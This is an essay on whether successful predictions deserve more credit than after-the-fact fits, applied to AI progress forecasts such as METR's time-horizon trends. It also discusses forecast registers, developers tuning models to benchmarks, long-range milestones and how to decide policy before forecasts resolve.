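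Howson sided with Mill. He was a Bayesian, so he measured support by how much the evidence changes a theory's probability. On this view, successful predictions seem to count for more because the theories behind them are usually less flexible. Suppose we think two theories equally likely. One says that time horizons double every seven months. The other allows ten equally likely doubling times, including seven months. If METR measures seven months, the first theory becomes ten times as probable as the second, which gave that result only a one-in-ten chance. The result is the same whether the theories were proposed before or after the measurement.

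Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, think the date matters in some cases. They compare two imaginary scientists. Penny Predictor forms a theory from the first part of the data and correctly predicts the rest, while Annie Accommodator has all the data before she starts. Annie may have overfitted, matching accidents in the data that won't recur. If we can see both theories, we can check for this with the Akaike information criterion, which penalises flexible models:

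$$\text{score} = \log \Pr(\text{data} \mid \text{best-fitting curve}) - k$$

Here $k$ is the number of adjustable parameters, and higher scores are better. The S-shaped curve has four parameters and the straight line has two. If the parcel counter is typically off by 1, the S-shaped curve scores −4.0 and the best straight line −5.0, leaving out a constant that they share. If it is typically off by 1.5, the line scores better, at −3.3 against −4.0. We can make this comparison without knowing when either curve was drawn. But if we can't see the theories or how they were chosen, Penny's success is evidence that she didn't overfit.

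The Akaike score has no penalty for curves that an analyst tried and discarded. Suppose a forecaster who understands a trend has a 90% chance of offering a rule that fits, while each rule from a forecaster who doesn't has a 5% chance of fitting by luck. If each forecaster tries one rule, a good fit makes the odds that the forecaster understands the trend 18 times higher. If forecasters who don't understand the trend each try 20 rules and show us their best, that rule will fit 64% of the time, and a good fit makes the odds only 1.4 times higher.

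If we know how many rules a forecaster tried, we can use the right factor no matter when the forecast was made. We usually don't know the number, so the date helps. A rule written down before the data exist can't be the best of 20 attempts to fit them. Timing is evidence about how someone chose a rule, and it adds nothing once we know the whole search. The philosopher Roger White thinks a successful prediction would add something even then, because we would still be unsure how reliable the method was. That is true, but we could also learn about its reliability by rerunning the recorded search on earlier periods.

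The date of a prediction also matters more for some rules than for others. Patrick Maher imagined one person who correctly predicts 99 coin flips and another who copies down the results afterwards. Both then predict that the next flip will be heads. We would trust the first person more, because the chance of getting all 99 right by luck is about 1 in $6 \times 10^{29}$, so they probably have some method we haven't noticed. Marc Lange pointed out that if the flips had strictly alternated between heads and tails, we would trust both people about equally, because anyone could see the pattern. A straight line through the logarithms of METR's time horizons is closer to Lange's case, apart from the choice of where to start it. The curve behind *AI 2027* is closer to Maher's because it had many parameters to tune.

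Peter Lipton argues that a successful prediction counts for more than a good fit because people who have to explain awkward data tend to fudge. Some chemists believed that burning releases a substance called phlogiston. When they learned that certain materials get heavier as they burn, they proposed that phlogiston had negative weight. People are poor judges of their own adjustments, so knowing that they had to adjust a theory is a reason for caution, even if they were sincere.

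In *Theory-Confirmation and History*, Worrall (2006) argues that how strongly data support a theory depends on whether its author needed them to build it, not on when they became known. Astronomers had known about an oddity in Mercury's orbit for decades before Einstein explained it, but he didn't use it to construct general relativity, so it strongly supports the theory. In *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, Worrall again argues that it doesn't matter whether the theory or the evidence came first. By this standard, METR was partly making a real prediction when it extended its trend backward, because it had fitted the line to systems from 2023 to 2025 without using the older systems' results.

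Worrall also explains that a fit can support a particular value within a theory, but only for someone with other reasons to accept the theory. For example, a physicist who already accepts that light is a wave can work out the wavelength of sodium light from an experiment. Similarly, if we assume that growth is exponential, we can calculate a doubling time from any two time horizons, and the curve will fit them perfectly. Testing that assumption takes at least a third time horizon.

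Worrall's standard is the right one in principle, but outsiders can't easily apply it. Forecasters may use what they know without noticing, or they may lie. *State of the field*, a survey of this debate, describes a scientist who pretends to predict data she has already collected, and suggests that we object because she is claiming more support than she has. If readers could see her whole search, the lie would gain her nothing. They usually can't, so a reliable date on her prediction is the easiest proof that she didn't use the data.

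The philosophers compare two people who end up with the same evidence. In practice, waiting also brings new evidence. Cotra's forecast is informative partly because METR has measured more systems since January, and anyone who fits a curve in 2027 will have those measurements too.

### One winner among a thousand

Freezing a forecast stops the forecaster from choosing a rule to suit the outcome, but readers can still choose a forecaster after seeing who was right. If 1,000 people each guess five coin flips, about 31 will get all five right, because each has a 1 in 32 chance. A journalist who then interviews one of the 31 will find a dated forecast and a perfect record, but only about one of the 31 will also get the next five flips right.

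A complete register solves this problem. With all 1,000 forecasts on file, rather than just one perfect record, we can compare the number of perfect records with the 31 we would expect from luck. If there were 80, we could infer that about 50 of those people had some real ability, though we couldn't tell which 50.

In early 2025, some forecasters extended the seven-month trend and others a faster one, so somebody was likely to be roughly right. That is a good reason not to be too impressed by whoever it was. But the measurements favour the faster curve over the slower one by the same factor, however many people made forecasts. And if horizons doubled every 3.6 months this year, we have some reason to expect similar growth next year, whereas five correct coin guesses don't help us predict the sixth flip. A large number of forecasters therefore weakens our trust in the successful forecaster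 more than our trust in the curve they used.

A public list of famous forecasts is a poor substitute for a register. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it calls the "loudest public predictions about AI". On August 15, 2026, it listed 12 predictions. Five had settled, and one of those had come true. We can't conclude from this that 20% of all AI forecasts come true, because famous predictions often attract attention for being bold, such as Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

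Predictions with short deadlines are also settled first. All five settled predictions were due by 2025, while Yann LeCun's prediction that human-level AI is about a decade away is still open. An early score for the list therefore mostly covers people who expected something dramatic soon.

The individual verdicts have problems as well. The ledger credits its one success, a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, to Eliezer Yudkowsky. But he gave it a chance of at least 16%, and if 16% was his real estimate, his Brier score was a poor 0.71. One of the four failures is Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 statement that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. The ledger counts it as wrong because the number of US radiologists rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. That is a fair reason to fault Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists, but it doesn't show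 whether people or machines read scans better.

The AI Digest survey for 2025, whose leaderboard shows every entrant, is much closer to a complete register.

### Developers read forecasts too

Unlike an earthquake forecast, a forecast of AI progress may affect what it predicts, because AI developers and their investors read it. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) argue that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent and may speed up development, while pessimistic ones may slow it down.

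Their main precedent is Moore's law, the forecast that the number of transistors on a chip would keep doubling at a steady rate. It began as an observation, but chip makers came to plan around it, and Gordon Moore said that companies that did not keep pace with it "will fall behind". The forecast's long success is good evidence of what the industry could do with a shared target, but weaker evidence that chips would have improved at that rate without one.

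Benchmarks influence developers more directly, because developers want good scores on the tests that people watch. Sarma and colleagues give two examples. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions, and the mathematicians who contributed problems weren't told until the day OpenAI announced o3's score. Meta entered a specially tuned version of Llama 4 Maverick in LM Arena, a leaderboard based on users' preferences, but the version it released to the public was substantially different.

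Anyone who predicts a benchmark score also has to predict developers' efforts to raise it. A forecaster who expected high scores on SWE-bench Verified because companies would compete over it was reasoning well. But if the forecaster offers the score as a sign of wider ability, developers spoil the test when they raise the score by training specifically for that benchmark.

Suppose scores rise by 30 points on a public test and by 20 on a private test of the same kind. Someone who predicted a 30-point rise on the public test was exactly right about the score, but overestimated the improvement in the ability it was meant to measure by about 10 points. We could only discover this with the private test, which supports Sarma and colleagues' recommendation to use tests that developers can't see. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML, and thought that developers hadn't trained for its format,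 which suggests that the difference could be important.

A sealed forecast can't influence anyone until it is opened, but developers can still train for the benchmark it names. A warning can have the opposite effect and prevent what it predicts. The AI Futures Project's condition about a deliberate slowdown covers that case.

A forecast can also affect the measurement. Dellsén points out in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction* that nobody can have doctored old data to suit a theory that didn't exist yet. If the engineer reads the counter herself in June 2028 and it hovers between 30 and 31, she may be tempted to write down 31, a temptation she didn't have in 2021. OpenAI was in a similar position when it both predicted and measured GPT-4's results.

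Syrjänen (2022) argues that predictions have their own problems, which leave them with no general or substantial advantage over fits. That seems too strong for AI forecasts. An independent organisation can measure the outcomes, which removes most of Dellsén's worry, but nobody can reconstruct an analyst's search for a good fit if the analyst didn't record it.

### From next year's scores to distant milestones

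Most people who follow AI forecasts care less about next year's benchmark scores than about when AI will be able to do most human work. Nobody has a track record on that question, because it hasn't happened. Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters can be well calibrated on precise, short-term questions and badly calibrated on vague, long-term ones. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on resolved questions was almost unrelated to their views about 2100.

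In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) argues that extrapolation works fairly well for tasks that AI can already do to some extent, and badly for tasks that it can't do at all. His best example is a table of important AI abilities that Andrew Ng published in 2016. It left out answering questions, reading comprehension, image generation, programming and mathematics, which were the abilities people cared about most by 2025. A forecaster in 2016 could have predicted every entry in the table correctly for a year and still have missed the abilities it left out.

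For tasks that AI can't do yet, Erdil prefers to start from what the human brain needs. The hard part is finding a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. Developers may already have used up to $10^{30}$ computer operations in total, and Erdil estimates that evolution needed at most $10^{45}$ to find the brain's algorithm. He treats each power of ten in between as equally likely to be the amount required. If the developers' total grows a thousandfold by 2030, it will cover three of those 15 powers of ten, which gives a 20% chance of success. He halves this in case the model is wrong, then argues that the true chance should be higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power.

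Erdil is right that extrapolation is weak, but his alternative is even harder to test. Starting from $10^{26}$, the low end of his range for past computing, would lower the 20% to 16%, and we couldn't learn from any result next year whether $10^{45}$ was a sensible limit.

The best way to deal with distant milestones is to find earlier questions on which rival theories make different predictions. The engineer can compare her line with the S-curve before June 2028. For June 2027, the line predicts 28 parcels a minute and the S-curve predicts 24, so next summer's count should give strong evidence about which is more accurate.

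AI forecasters may have to wait longer. Suppose one expects time horizons to double every five months. Another expects superexponential growth, in which the first doubling also takes five months but each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

| Months from now | Doublings at a steady pace | Doublings at a quickening pace | Second horizon divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 1.15 |
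| 24 | 4.8 | 6.2 | 2.65 |
| 36 | 7.2 | 12.1 | 29 |

After a year, the two forecasts differ by 15%. METR's change of tasks in January 2026 raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, so the choice of tasks could easily hide a 15% difference. Either forecast could be almost exactly right about the first year without giving us reason to reject the other, even though they differ by a factor of 29 for the third year. The fourth premise is the weakest because a successful one-year forecast may support many curves that later diverge widely.

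Choosing questions on which the theories disagree helps more than asking more questions. If two theories both give a milestone a 90% chance, reaching it provides no evidence for one over the other, and neither would reaching a hundred others like it. If one theory gives it 70% and the other 30%, reaching it multiplies the odds in favour of the first theory by 2.3. Reaching four independent milestones of this kind would multiply the odds by about 30.

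Sarma and colleagues suggest several ways to test competing views of AI progress. People who think current methods are enough for human-level AI and people who expect a plateau disagree about whether systems from training runs costing $10 billion or more will handle unfamiliar kinds of problems. People who expect a sudden acceleration can track how much AI research AI is doing. That measure is ambiguous, though, because companies might need more and more automation just to maintain the present pace.

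They are less hopeful about an early answer on how quickly AI will change the economy. We would expect rapid adoption with little effect on productivity statistics both if AI were slow to transform work and in the early years of a large but delayed boom, such as the one that followed electricity. Because the rival theories make the same predictions about the near future, frozen forecasts of the next few years can't do much to show which is right.

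### Deciding before the answer arrives

Suppose the parcel company has to decide by March 2027 whether it needs a second sorting machine. Nobody can score the engineer's note until June 2028, and next summer's count will also come too late. The company has only six counts, two curves that diverge, and a walk-forward backtest in which straight lines missed by an average of 2.0 parcels a minute. It has to decide on this thin evidence, because doing nothing would mean going without a second machine.

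AI policy often has the same problem. Sarma and colleagues note that if the shortest credible timelines are right, governments and companies will have to make their most important decisions before the evidence is available. Whether they should wait for it depends on how much harm waiting would do.

Suppose a government can start a $100 million programme now to test AI systems for dangerous abilities, or wait two years until a frozen forecast resolves. There is a 60% chance that the forecast will show that the programme isn't needed, so waiting saves $60 million on average. But if dangerous abilities arrive during those two years, being unprepared will cost $2 billion. Waiting is the worse choice if the chance of them arriving is above 3%, since 3% of $2 billion is $60 million. These numbers are invented, and the example favours waiting by assuming that the forecast would show for certain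 whether the programme is needed.

A backtest that only narrows the chance to between 5% and 20% can be good enough for a decision like this, because the whole range is above the 3% threshold. But if someone puts the cost of being unprepared at $200 billion, the threshold falls to 0.03%, and no backtest of AI progress can show whether the chance is above or below that. Sarma and colleagues make a similar objection to arguments from catastrophe, which can justify almost any precaution if the imagined harm is large enough. Precautions also do harm that is hard to see, such as when a badly designed rule prevents research.

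They recommend starting with measures that would be useful on any timeline, such as hiring people who can evaluate AI systems. Some other measures can wait for visible effects. For example, a government can expand retraining when jobs start to disappear, unless they disappear too suddenly for retraining to help. The decision is harder for measures that make sense only if AI advances quickly but would come too late if a government waited to see whether it does. For those, a backtest, discounted for the search that produced it, may be the best evidence available.

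Someone who acts on a backtest can also use a frozen forecast. The parcel company could rent a second machine in March 2027 instead of buying one, and write into the contract that it will return the machine if the June count is below 26, halfway between the two predictions.
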